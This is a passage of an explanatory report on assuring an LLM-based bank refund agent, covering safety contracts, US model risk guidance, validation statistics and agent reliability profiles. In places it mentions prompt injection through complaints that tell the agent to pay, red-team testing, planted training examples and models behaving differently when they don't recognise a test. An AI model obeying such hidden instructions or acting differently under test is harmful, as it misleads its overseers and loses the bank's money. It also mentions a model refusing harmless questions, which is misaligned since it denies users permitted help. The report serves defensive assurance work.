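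The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also lists contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open problem. There is no agreed way to write one, since according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do and with what containment. For now, the method is better at exposing gaps in the evidence than at proving that an agent is safe.

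### Approving a part before anyone knows the product

Other industries already approve components whose final use is unknown. Carmakers, for example, buy software from developers who didn't know which car it would go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, the developer must guess the safety requirements, build the part to meet them, and list them in a manual together with its assumptions about use. The integrator, the company that puts the part into a larger system, must check that the guessed requirements match the real ones and that the assumptions hold. If either check fails, the part is unsuitable or needs extra safety measures.

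Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues worked through a case with two wheel loaders (construction vehicles with a bucket on a lifting arm) in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Both use the same software component to move the arm to a preset position. One of its guarantees is that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the target. This allows 0.02 for error in the angle sensor, 0.01 for the arm's mechanism and 0.01 for the component itself, so three-quarters of the allowance is for parts the component's developer doesn't supply.

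The smaller loader, which often works in public places, has a better sensor and a safeguard against corruption of the stored target, so the guarantee holds. On the giant loader, the guarantee doesn't hold because the assumption about the mechanism's accuracy fails. This is acceptable because the machine works on closed sites at jobs that need little precision, where a small positioning error isn't a hazard. Other guarantees must hold on every machine. For example, the component must switch itself off above a set driving speed, which no manufacturer may set above 20 km/h.

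The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has a stricter version in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), guidance that is still active and covers software, such as operating systems, that goes into many aircraft systems. For each objective in the airborne software standard, the developer states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, and what work remains. The credit is only partial if the integrator has anything left to do, even if the developer has spelled out exactly what to do. The integrator must validate the assumptions, finish the remaining work, study the list of known problems and report new ones. The FAA writes an acceptance letter for the component only after approving a first product that contains it. The letter typically includes a reminder that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

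The third precedent comes from accountancy and is the one a bank is most likely to meet. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor examines a service company's controls over matters such as security. The company will often have suppliers of its own, and it can choose between two ways of dealing with them:

- Under the *carve-out* method, the auditor leaves the supplier's work out of the examination. The company must still describe what the supplier does and which controls it expects the supplier to have, as Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains.
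- Under the *inclusive* method, the auditor tests both organisations and gives an opinion that covers both, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. With either method, the report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves.

Schellman, an audit firm, recommends that a service company using a carve-out check whether the supplier's own report contains a clean opinion, whether the supplier's auditor found exceptions that matter, and whether the service company operates the controls that the supplier expects of its customers. Some kinds of examination do not permit a carve-out. A comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022) describes a broader cybersecurity examination in which management is responsible for every control, including those that a third party performs.

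In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the fictional company RobotCorp carves the base model out of its safety case. The case covers the coding agent as RobotCorp configured it, while the Gemini 2.5 base and the internet are listed as things the case relies on but doesn't assure. This usefully shows where the evidence stops, but someone still has to supply the rest. If the vendor gives the bank a SOC 2 report that carves out the laboratory, the bank may learn a good deal about the vendor's access controls but nothing about whether the model understands complaints.

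### Where the precedents stop helping

The lifting-arm component has a few inputs, most of them numbers with a known range. A simple program can check whether a speed is between 0 and 200 km/h, but it is harder for any program to check whether a customer's letter resembles the letters a laboratory used to test its model.

Unused functions are also a problem. ISO 26262 accepts a component with functions the integrator doesn't need, provided the integrator can make sure they stay off. ZVEI's suggestions include checking that the application calls only the functions it needs. But a language model takes every request, whether for a refund or a poem, as text through the same interface rather than through separate functions. The vendor can therefore withhold tools from the model but can't switch off its other abilities.

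*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which developers keep altering through retraining, new data and additional tools. An FAA acceptance letter carries over to a new project only if the component is unchanged. The difference depends partly on the contract, because the vendor can stay on a fixed version for as long as the laboratory offers it.

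Access also depends partly on contracts. The FAA guidance requires the developer to make its data available to the regulator regardless of any commercial agreements, and to give the integrator the source code and test results or put some of that material in escrow. The vendor gets much less from the laboratory.

The biggest difference may be that nobody can write the guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns software that controls physical machinery, calls full verification of a general-purpose model a distant prospect and notes that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to specify what the model should do. It therefore proposes limiting a model's authority in a safety-critical system to what the available evidence supports, rather than requiring full verification before the model can have any part in one. The integrator's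 duties thus transfer to AI much better than the supplier's guarantee does, because the vendor can list and check its assumptions even if the laboratory promises very little.

### The refund agent as a claim tree

A claim tree puts the claim that matters at the top and the claims that support it underneath. The bank's claim about overcharged customers rests on the three steps described earlier, and the step about the model divides further:

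- The agent refunds only customers whom the bank overcharged.
  - The vendor's software gives the model the whole complaint and the right account records.
  - The model correctly decides whether the records show an overcharge.
    - It identifies the fee that the customer means.
    - It applies the bank's price list correctly.
    - It ignores instructions hidden in the complaint.
  - The software pays only what the model requested, into the right account.

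Suppose the laboratory offers an unusually specific guarantee that the model decides correctly in 99% of cases if four assumptions hold. The vendor and the bank review each assumption.

| The laboratory assumes that | At the bank | What the vendor or bank does |
|---|---|---|
| the software separates the customer's text from the instructions | This is true | Checks the code |
| complaints are under ten pages long | Nobody knows | Measures last year's complaints |
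| complaints are in English | This is false for one in 20 | Sends the rest to staff until the vendor has tested the model on them |
| the account records are complete | This is false | Has to change how the agent works |

The records are incomplete because branch employees can refund a fee at the counter, and those refunds reach the central database overnight. Suppose a customer gets her $35 back at a branch in the morning and complains in writing that afternoon. The database still contains two fees and no refund. The model correctly concludes that the records show an overcharge, and the software refunds her a second time.

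The top claim is now false, although the model did what the laboratory said it would. More tests of the model would not have revealed the problem if all the test records were complete. The vendor had promised to pass on everything in the bank's database, but the laboratory had assumed the model would receive everything that had happened on the account. The promise and the assumption are each reasonable by themselves, and the mistake only appears when someone compares them.

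The bank could hold each refund until the next morning and have the agent look up the account again. The person at the gate could then approve the agent with that restriction.

Some invented numbers show what the failed assumption costs. Say that the software supplies the right material for 99.9% of complaints, the model decides correctly for 99%, and the payment step works for 99.9%. The simplest bound in the three-layer position paper adds the rates for three steps and subtracts 2:

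0.999 + 0.99 + 0.999 − 2 = 0.988

So the agent handles at least 98.8% of complaints correctly, whether or not the failures are related. If the steps tend to fail on the same complaints, the figure is higher, up to 99%. Overlap helps here, unlike when one model checks another, because every step has to work. But the guarantee doesn't cover complaints from customers with a branch refund that hasn't reached the database. If those are 3% of complaints, the bank can count on only about 95.8%.

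Software can check some of these conditions while the agent runs. Xiao and colleagues built a program that checks an agent's tool calls against contracts without using a model. A program like theirs could block any refund that exceeds the limit or that the agent requests before looking up the account. It could not detect the missing branch refund, because the tool calls would contain no sign of it, so someone who knows how the branches work would have to find that problem.

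The tree also shows which claims need rechecking when something changes. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a payment provider alters its access policy, and one can follow the branches from that condition to every claim that depends on it and leave the others alone. If the laboratory releases a new version of the model, the bank keeps its evidence about the payment step but can no longer rely on the 99% figure. The position paper similarly says that the structure of the contracts survives a change of model, while the probabilities need fresh estimates. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes that financial firms reauthorise an agent at each such change, because periodic reviews alone are not enough.

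### Whether the order has to be strict

A claim tree shows how claims depend on each other, but people needn't collect the evidence from the bottom up. Even in aviation, a component gets its acceptance letter only after the first product containing it has passed. Šljivo and colleagues expect developers to complete some of a component's guarantees once it is inside a real machine, because nobody can establish them earlier. Mökander and colleagues want application logs to lead to changes in the model and its published list of limitations.

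Suppose staff at the bank notice that the agent misreads dates when customers put the day before the month. The vendor tries the same complaints with a different prompt, gets the same errors, and reports them to the laboratory. The laboratory can repair the model, add such dates to its tests, or narrow its guarantee by assuming that all dates are unambiguous. An insurer that uses the same model for claims would then know to check its own dates.

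This feedback is worth having, but it can spoil the tests. If the laboratory trains the model on the reported complaints, the next version will probably handle those cases correctly, but that reveals little about how it handles other dates. Mökander and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The bank should therefore keep some of the failures to itself and use them to check the repair.

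The laboratory also needs a reason to act on the report. The FAA guidance requires developers and integrators to set up a process for sharing information about problems and to agree on continuing support. A bank that deals with the laboratory only through a vendor may have no agreement with the laboratory.

How strict the order must be depends largely on whether the bank can undo a mistake. If employees approve every refund, the bank can reasonably start before the laboratory's evidence is complete, and their decisions will provide some of the missing evidence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a more powerful bank agent that can start transfers and change payees' details, and requires explicit authorisation for its irreversible, high-consequence actions. The bank needs the evidence about the model's decisions before it lets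 an agent make such transfers unsupervised, because it can't use later findings to get the money back.

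## Verifying the underlying model

Somebody has to establish that the model decides 99% of cases correctly before the bank can rely on a guarantee of that figure. Banks have more practice at this than most organisations. They have long used statistical models to score borrowers and estimate losses, and their supervisors expect that people independent enough to be objective will challenge those models. Nagaraj and Lee consider the banks' procedures the most mature version of the lifecycle, so they use them as a template for agents in any industry.

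### The US guidance and what it leaves out

Three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, issued the current guidance on model risk management, SR 26-2, on April 17, 2026. According to the accompanying letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2 replaces both the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

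The new guidance covers fewer systems because it defines a model more narrowly. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the two definitions. The old one covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The new one requires the method to be "complex", drops the word "mathematical", and excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that uses no such theory.

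A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default is still plainly a model, but it is less clear whether a language model that reads a complaint and outputs a refund request counts as one. *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes risk managers struggling with the question "when is a model not a model?" The agencies left this unsettled in SR 26-2, where a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

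The same footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that, for the tools it excludes, a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". The bank therefore still has to govern its refund agent, but must work out how. The guidance is advisory even for the models it covers, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a coming request for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, and the OCC (2026) has since written a separate framework for its examiners. By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's principles apply to every model that informs business decisions, including AI, and that Canadian rules due to take effect in May 2027 explicitly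 cover AI.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions*, tried to fill the American gap with a framework of four steps:

1. The bank decides whether to permit the use at all. The AI must have no authority to decide anything substantive by itself, its output must rest on an approved rule or process, its role must have clear limits, and people must be able to oversee it. A use that fails any of these conditions can't go ahead.
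2. The bank rates the risk by how close the output comes to a business decision and how much harm a bad output could do. If both are high, the risk is critical.
3. The bank checks that the AI has complete, current and approved material to work from, because a model may otherwise fill the gaps with plausible text.
4. The bank measures the output for accuracy, completeness, invented facts and so on, and keeps measuring once the system is in use.

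The refund agent fails the first step of Wang and colleagues' framework because it decides who gets a refund. The framework excludes autonomous systems unless a bank justifies them separately. Even when an AI only drafts replies to complaints, Wang and colleagues would keep staff involved throughout if the reply concerns a business decision. They name things to measure but don't set passing scores. The framework would be useful if the bank turned its agent into a drafting assistant. Otherwise, the bank has to rely on the general principles.

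An organization can apply SR 26-2 voluntarily. The guidance calls for validating a model before its first use in most cases. If the model is urgently needed before validation, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

### Conceptual soundness

To judge the conceptual soundness of a model that estimates which borrowers will default, validators ask why the developers chose this method and these inputs, where they got the data, what they assumed, and how they tested the result. A pass means that the design is a reasonable way to estimate defaults and that the developers' evidence supports it, though the estimates could still be wrong.

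According to the guidance, good development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. The laboratory that trained the refund agent's model did not have bank fees in mind, so the validators can't ask whether it chose the right training data for judging such fees. They couldn't inspect that data properly anyway. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) adapt the older guidance to generative models at Wells Fargo and call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of data on this scale.

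Validators instead examine the choices that the bank or its vendor did make. They read the published research on the model's strengths and weaknesses, then ask why the developers picked this model, worded the prompt as they did, and chose particular settings for generating text. SR 26-2 allows this, since it accepts comparisons with other models, or measures of interpretability, where a review of the theory isn't practical. But a pass is now weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model was a sensible choice. The main reason to expect it to judge refunds well is that it has done well at other tasks.

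### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank can check after a year whether about 30 defaulted. A pass means that, for borrowers like those tested, the model's errors stayed within limits the bank had set.

No later event reliably shows whether a refund decision was right. A customer who receives $35 that the bank didn't owe her, for example, will rarely report the mistake. The bank therefore has to have staff decide the same complaints and compare their decisions with the model's. Some of the model's apparent errors will turn out to be staff errors.

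The bank has to do this work even if a general-purpose model has an overall score, because an average over code and ledgers doesn't show how well the model handles either. SR 26-2 warns that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if somebody misapplies it, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues see more of this risk in models that can do many things out of the box. They also describe two practical difficulties for validators. The software picks each word partly at random, so validators may not be able to reproduce a result exactly, and free text doesn't come sorted into categories they could sample from.

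For the sorting problem, they suggest using software to group texts by meaning and then sampling from each group. A random sample of all the texts can contain too few on a rare topic. For example, if 2% of complaints are about foreign-exchange fees, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them. Even if the model gets all ten right, the bank can be 95% confident only that the model's error rate on such complaints is below 26%. To bring that figure down to 1%, the bank would need to test about 300 such complaints and find no errors.

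### Ongoing monitoring

Validators who monitor a loan-default model mostly watch for changes in the world around it, such as a recession or a new type of loan. A pass means the model still performs about as well as it did when the bank approved it, so the earlier evidence still applies.

The refund agent's model can change as well. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that the older guidance largely assumed a validated model stays stable between reviews. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a supplier can update the model entirely outside the bank's process for approving changes, which leaves the bank with a valid-looking approval for a model it no longer uses. Someone can also change what the model is used for by editing the agent's instructions, without changing the model itself. SR 11-7 called for reviewing each model at least once a year, while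 SR 26-2 sets no interval. A yearly review of a rented language model could miss several versions.

Monitoring also needs enough cases to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose the model gets 0.5% of complaints wrong when the bank approves it. Each month, staff recheck 500 new decisions, and the bank investigates if eight or more are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 0.5%, there would be a false alarm about once every 20 years. If it rose to 2%, the check would have about a 78% chance of catching the increase each month. But if it doubled to 1%, the monthly chance would be only 13%, and the bank would take seven or eight months on average to detect the increase. At 100,000 complaints a year, the model would make about 300 extra wrong decisions in that time.

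### What laboratories provide

A bank validating a general-purpose model mostly has to rely on what the laboratory publishes or hands over, whereas validators of a credit default model can usually work from the developer's files. SR 26-2 recognises that suppliers may withhold their code and data, and EU law requires them to document some of it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
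|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations (scores on standard sets of tasks) | That this version, with the stated settings, reached a certain score on those tasks | That it will do as well on the bank's complaints, or that it hadn't seen the questions in training |
| Safety evaluations (tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour) | How often the model misbehaved in the situations the testers chose | How it behaves in other situations, or when it doesn't recognise a test |
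| System card (the laboratory's report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards) | What the laboratory says it tested and which problems it admits to | Whether the laboratory left anything out |
| Red-team report (a record of deliberate attacks) | That certain attacks work | That no other attack would |
| Training-data summary | The broad kinds of source, and often how recent they are | What the model learned from them, or whether anyone planted harmful examples |
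| Signed weights | That a file is the one the laboratory released | That the model in the file is any good |
| Version identifier | Which version the supplier says it is running | That nothing behind the name has changed |

Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. If ten people spend a week attacking a model and fail, they have shown only that it can withstand that much effort from them. A red-team report is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes the attackers' skill, time and access.

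Signatures are the most conclusive evidence in the table, but also among the narrowest. A laboratory can reduce the file of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to a short fingerprint and sign it with a secret key. Anyone who has the file can recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. But the bank's vendor rents the model over the internet, so it doesn't have the file and has to trust a version name. Some names refer to one dated version, while others always refer to the newest, so a vendor that uses the second kind could get a different model overnight without changing its own code.

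*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* argues that model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and static prompt logs can't prove what an agent did. It recommends that financial firms keep everything needed to rerun a decision, including the model's weights, the exact tool inputs and the settings that control randomness. If the supplier won't release these, the paper advises firms to delegate less to the agent or run a model on their own computers. Keeping these records makes sense for a disputed refund, but it is less useful for approving the model in the first place, because rerunning a decision doesn't show whether it was right.

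### Average scores and bad cases

Capability scores usually report how often a model is right on a single attempt, averaged over many questions, and a good average can hide serious weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that might change the names, clause order or layout. Every model answered every question six times.

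Their strict score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of a model's six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on the ordinary measure but only 5/15, or 33%, on this one. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the family's score.

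| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strict measure. A vendor comparing the first and last models in the table would see a gap of about 7 points on the usual measure and 29 on the strict one. (Opus loses about 4 of those points because it refused to answer some harmless questions.)

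Some of the drop comes from errors compounding over 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try score would imply a strict score of about 0.978^16, or 70%. It scored much higher because it gets nearly every question right every time, and its errors are concentrated in a few that it always gets wrong. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always gets wrong, and the rest from questions it only sometimes gets wrong.

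The vendor could reduce the occasional errors by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but this wouldn't fix the permanent ones. Testing similar questions isn't a reliable way to find those. When a leading model failed any of the four questions in a family, it usually failed only one. Different models also tended to fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the models did far better on the other three. Validators who compare a model with its rivals, as SR 26-2 allows, may therefore find that they all give the same wrong answer.

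These results probably understate how well the refund agent would do. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test doesn't represent everyday requests. People working alone got 91% of the original questions right, a lower score than most of the models in the table get on a single try. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and on text-only question families the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. The bank should worry more if customers attach photographs of their statements. But the models also made one type of error that carries over to text, sometimes answering the familiar version of a puzzle and missing a detail that the question had changed. They could make the same mistake with a complaint that looks like an ordinary double charge but involves one fee on each of two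 accounts.

The results also depend on how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which the customer can often set. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the strict measure at low effort and 68% at the highest effort. A vendor that lowers the setting to save money can't rely on scores measured at a higher setting.

Even the strict score is an average over families, so it doesn't measure the true worst case. At the bank, the worst case might be a customer who keeps rewording his complaint until the agent pays him.

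### A specification for the refund agent's model

The bank and the vendor could agree on a specification like the one below. The thresholds are illustrative, and a bank with more to lose would choose stricter ones. The vendor runs the model with the agent's real prompt but simulated tools, so no test moves money. Someone who had no part in choosing the model marks the results.

| Requirement | Test | Passing result |
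|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record the dated model version, the prompt and the reasoning setting with every result | All three match the agent that goes live |
| Scope | Use text complaints about fees, in English and under ten pages, with complete account records | Approval covers only complaints of this kind |
| Few wrong refunds | 3,000 past complaints that staff found unjustified | The model requests a refund for at most 20 |
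| Few wrong refusals | 3,000 past complaints that staff found justified | The model refuses, or gets the amount wrong, for at most 20 |
| Consistency | 300 complaints, each in four versions, with four runs per version | All 16 decisions are correct for at least 285 complaints |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | 1,000 unjustified complaints that contain instructions to pay | The model requests no refunds |
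| Knowing when to stop | 500 complaints outside the scope, such as ones with missing records | The model refers at least 484 to staff |
| Stability | 500 live decisions that staff recheck each month | Fewer than eight are wrong |

Twenty errors in 3,000 is 0.67%, which is stricter than the 1% that the laboratory's guarantee allows. The margin makes it unlikely that a model with too high an error rate will pass by luck. A model with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 4% chance of passing each test, while a model with a rate of 0.5% would have about a 92% chance. Testing the two types of error separately keeps the 99% figure from depending on the mix of complaints. In a single combined test with mostly justified complaints, a model that paid everybody could do quite well.

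The consistency test is mainly for catching erratic models. A model that errs at random on 1% of attempts would get all 16 decisions right for only about 85% of complaints, and would fail. If the errors always fell on the same 1% of versions, the figure would be about 96% and the model would usually pass. The bank therefore has to rely on the two larger tests to find such errors.

No failures in 1,000 attacks suggests a success rate below 0.3% for attacks like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence about new attacks, because attackers don't choose them at random. The bank could also give a red team two weeks to find an attack that works, and withhold approval until the vendor has blocked any it finds.

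If each past complaint takes five minutes to judge, the bank's staff would need 500 hours to judge the 6,000 complaints in the two larger tests. That is a lot for one agent, but the staff's answers remain valid when the laboratory releases a new version of the model, so the vendor can repeat the tests with little extra work. Reusing the tests stops working if somebody tunes the prompt to those complaints. A defect that affects one complaint in 10,000 would also still have about a 55% chance of not appearing in any of the 6,000.

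## Assuring the deployed agent

A model could pass every test in that specification and still end up in an agent that no bank should run. The tests use simulated tools, so they can't show whether the real payment system enforces the $200 ceiling or whether the agent's credentials also open accounts unrelated to the complaint. They also can't show whether employees read unusual refund requests before approving them. The bank needs separate evidence about the agent's purpose, how much it decides by itself, what it can access, how it is contained, and what the logs record.

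*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a standard record for this evidence. Its first author is Mike Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency. Hsu and his colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles for real agents, so the format is still an untested design.

### A claim about one deployment

The profile covers a specific deployment because the bank's settings determine what an agent can reach. The same product is much less risky in a test environment with read-only credentials than in live use with credentials that let it move money. The profile therefore records the whole configuration, who is accountable for it, and when it was in force. The vendor's test results can go into the supporting file, but they can't replace a claim about the deployment.

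That claim is that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary, which Hsu and colleagues write as

S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)

Here D is the deployment, T is its autonomy tier, and O is the operational design domain, the setting in which the agent should work. A+ and A− are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the control envelope, the layers of containment and oversight around it.

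The claim about the domain is false if the agent keeps handling a complaint that is really about a mortgage. The claim about actions is false if the credentials allow an action outside A+, even one the agent has never tried. The claim about controls is false if the bank documented a control that nobody switched on.

### Who takes over when the agent can't continue

The autonomy tiers resemble the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. An agent's tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over if it gets stuck.

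| Tier | The refund agent at this tier | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Summarises the complaint for an employee, who decides and pays | Nobody needs to, because the employee is doing the work |
| T1 | Looks up an account or drafts a reply each time an employee asks | The employee |
| T2 | Works through the whole complaint, but an employee approves each refund | The employee |
| T3 | Pays refunds by itself, and asks for help when it is unsure or a set trigger occurs | An employee, after the agent asks |
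| T4 | Pays refunds without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | Software, which puts the agent into a tested safe state and tells someone afterwards |

If nobody has specified an agent's limits or its fallback, it gets the status U, for unprofiled. The bank must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept the high risk.

The boundary between T2 and T3 depends on how employees behave. If the agent is right 99% of the time, an employee who approves every refund without reading it is also right 99% of the time, and gets through the queue much faster. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent supervised this way as T3, regardless of its software settings. They suggest checking for this by looking at how long approvals take and how often employees edit or reject proposals, and by occasionally planting wrong proposals that software intercepts before any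 money moves.

Suppose the bank plants 100 wrong proposals and its employees catch 60. If the agent makes 1,000 wrong proposals a year, employees will miss about 400, assuming the planted ones are as easy to spot as the real ones. Human approval is useful at that rate, but it does not make an agent built on an unreliable model reliable. Nobody yet knows which approval times or rejection rates should count as real review, and Hsu and colleagues say this needs field testing.

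A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. A T4 agent with well-tested limits may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

### Actions and controls

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data (A1) to creating or delegating to other agents (A12). Moving funds (A9) counts as irreversible. Judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

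A $35 refund is hard to classify. Class A8 covers limited transactions that someone can partly reverse, such as a trade within its cancellation window. If the bank holds each refund overnight, staff can cancel it until morning, but after that the customer can spend the money, so A9 is the cautious choice.

The draft lists 55 controls for the control envelope, divided into six layers. Nine belong to the model layer, including flagging irreversible steps, expressing uncertainty and refusing work outside the agent's scope. The other 46 cover tools, the harness, the computing environment, links between agents, and shared platforms. So some of the model's behaviour counts as a control even in a framework built around the deployment. Most of the nine aren't strictly containment, because they work only as long as the model behaves as expected.

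### Levels and floors

A profile can rest on three levels of evidence:

- *Level 1, asserted.* Software compiles the profile from the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent. This can still expose conflicts, such as a policy that promises read-only access when the credential also allows changes.
- *Level 2, validated.* The bank tests the agent in its own environment.
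- *Level 3, verified.* A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report.

Each axis gets its own level, and the profile's headline level is the lowest of them:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

If the bank pays an assessor to attack the $200 ceiling but only has a written description of the agent's domain, the agent's headline level is Level 1. This rule is good because it stops strong evidence about the ceiling from making the whole agent look well tested. But Levels 2 and 3 differ in who runs the tests, and an assessor who tests the agent on 500 complaints would usually miss the same rare defects as the bank.

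A separate mark shows that an assessor has also run the agent in a shared test environment, which allows comparisons between banks. The mark doesn't raise the level, because the shared environment differs from any one bank's own.

Profiles also contain *floors*, conditions that the agent must pass however well it does elsewhere. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, illustrates why averages need this kind of backstop. His index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on behaviour, context, compliance and governance, then combines the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. The penalty is mild, though. An agent with three scores of 95 and a 40 for governance gets 81 on an ordinary average and 77 on the geometric one. The index therefore also has "hard blocks", such as a breach of the rules on tool use, that push the result below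 the threshold for release. (Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index.)

Some floors in the sample profiles from Hsu and colleagues count attempts. For example, their coding agent fails if it attempts a catastrophic action during testing, even if the harness blocks it. This is sensible, because a blocked attempt does no damage but shows what would happen if the block failed. It also means that part of the deployment test is a test of the model.

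### A profile for the refund agent

The profile below is illustrative. "Model evidence" means evidence about how the model decides, from either the laboratory or tests of the complete agent.

| Field | Entry | Does it need model evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Dated model version, prompt, tools, credentials and hosting; the head of complaints is the owner | No, though the supplier has to confirm the version |
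| Autonomy (T) | T3: pays refunds by itself and refers doubtful complaints to staff | Yes, where only the model can notice the doubt |
| Domain (O) | Fee complaints from retail customers, in English text under ten pages, with complete account records | Partly: software can measure length, but the model must recognise a complaint that is really about fraud |
| Permitted actions (A+) | Read, analyse, draft, refer to staff, write case notes, reply to the customer, refund a fee (A1 to A5, A7, A9) | No |
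| Prohibited actions (A−) | All other classes, and any payment that isn't a fee refund | No |
| Controls outside the model (C) | $200 ceiling, one refund per fee, overnight hold, daily spending cap, log of every tool call, off switch | No |
| Controls inside the model (C) | Expresses uncertainty; ignores instructions hidden in complaints | Yes |
| Floors on payments | No refund above the ceiling, no second refund of a fee, no payment into another customer's account | No |
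| Floors on decisions | At most 20 wrong refunds and 20 wrong refusals, in 3,000 complaints each; no refunds requested in 1,000 attacks | Yes |
| Out of scope | Photographs, other languages, business accounts, loans | No |
| Validity | One month, or until someone changes the model, prompt, tools, credentials or controls | Partly: the bank has to learn that the model changed |

The bank could fill in about half of this table without knowing which laboratory made the model. Those fields describe what the agent is allowed to do, and the evidence for them is in credentials, code and settings. The fields about whether the agent uses its permissions well require evidence about the model. The bank can gather much of that evidence by testing the agent, so the profile doesn't require anyone to approve the model first. Hsu and colleagues let a supplier's model tests reduce what the bank has to demonstrate,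 but never replace evidence about the deployment.

Even a complete profile wouldn't show that the agent complies with every rule. The draft measures operational reliability and leaves fairness, consumer compliance, data governance and cybersecurity to other frameworks. An agent could meet all of these floors and still refuse customers with imperfect written English more often than others with equally good cases.

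### When a profile lapses

Every profile has an invalidation list, which sorts changes into those that void the profile, those that require a partial retest, and those that don't matter. The profile is normally void if the agent moves into a new domain, gains a more consequential class of action, or loses a critical control, or if the model or harness changes in a way that could alter the tested behaviour.

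Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full evaluation and which need only a limited one, and some changes are hard to classify. If the bank raises the ceiling from $200 to $2,000, the model may judge ordinary complaints exactly as before, but each mistake could cost ten times as much and fraudsters would have more reason to target the agent. The old test of hidden instructions would then be weak evidence.

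Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank agent that handles failed payments. New model versions are on the agent's list of triggers for suspension, so when one arrives, the bank suspends the profile until someone has retested the agent. The agent could keep working in the meantime if employees approved every refund. However, the bank can only suspend the profile if it hears about the change. In a footnote, they suggest instead that a profile expire after a set number of days unless someone renews it. This would suit a rented model, which can change without notice.

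Separate profiles become impractical when a bank has very many agents. According to the draft, 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform. A platform fault, such as a credential template that grants too much access, would affect every agent at once but wouldn't appear in any agent's profile. The draft therefore gives the platform a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets upper limits for every agent built on it. The platform's software must cap each agent's autonomy, block prohibited classes of action, stop agents from reaching data outside their authorised context, and record the permissions in force in each session.

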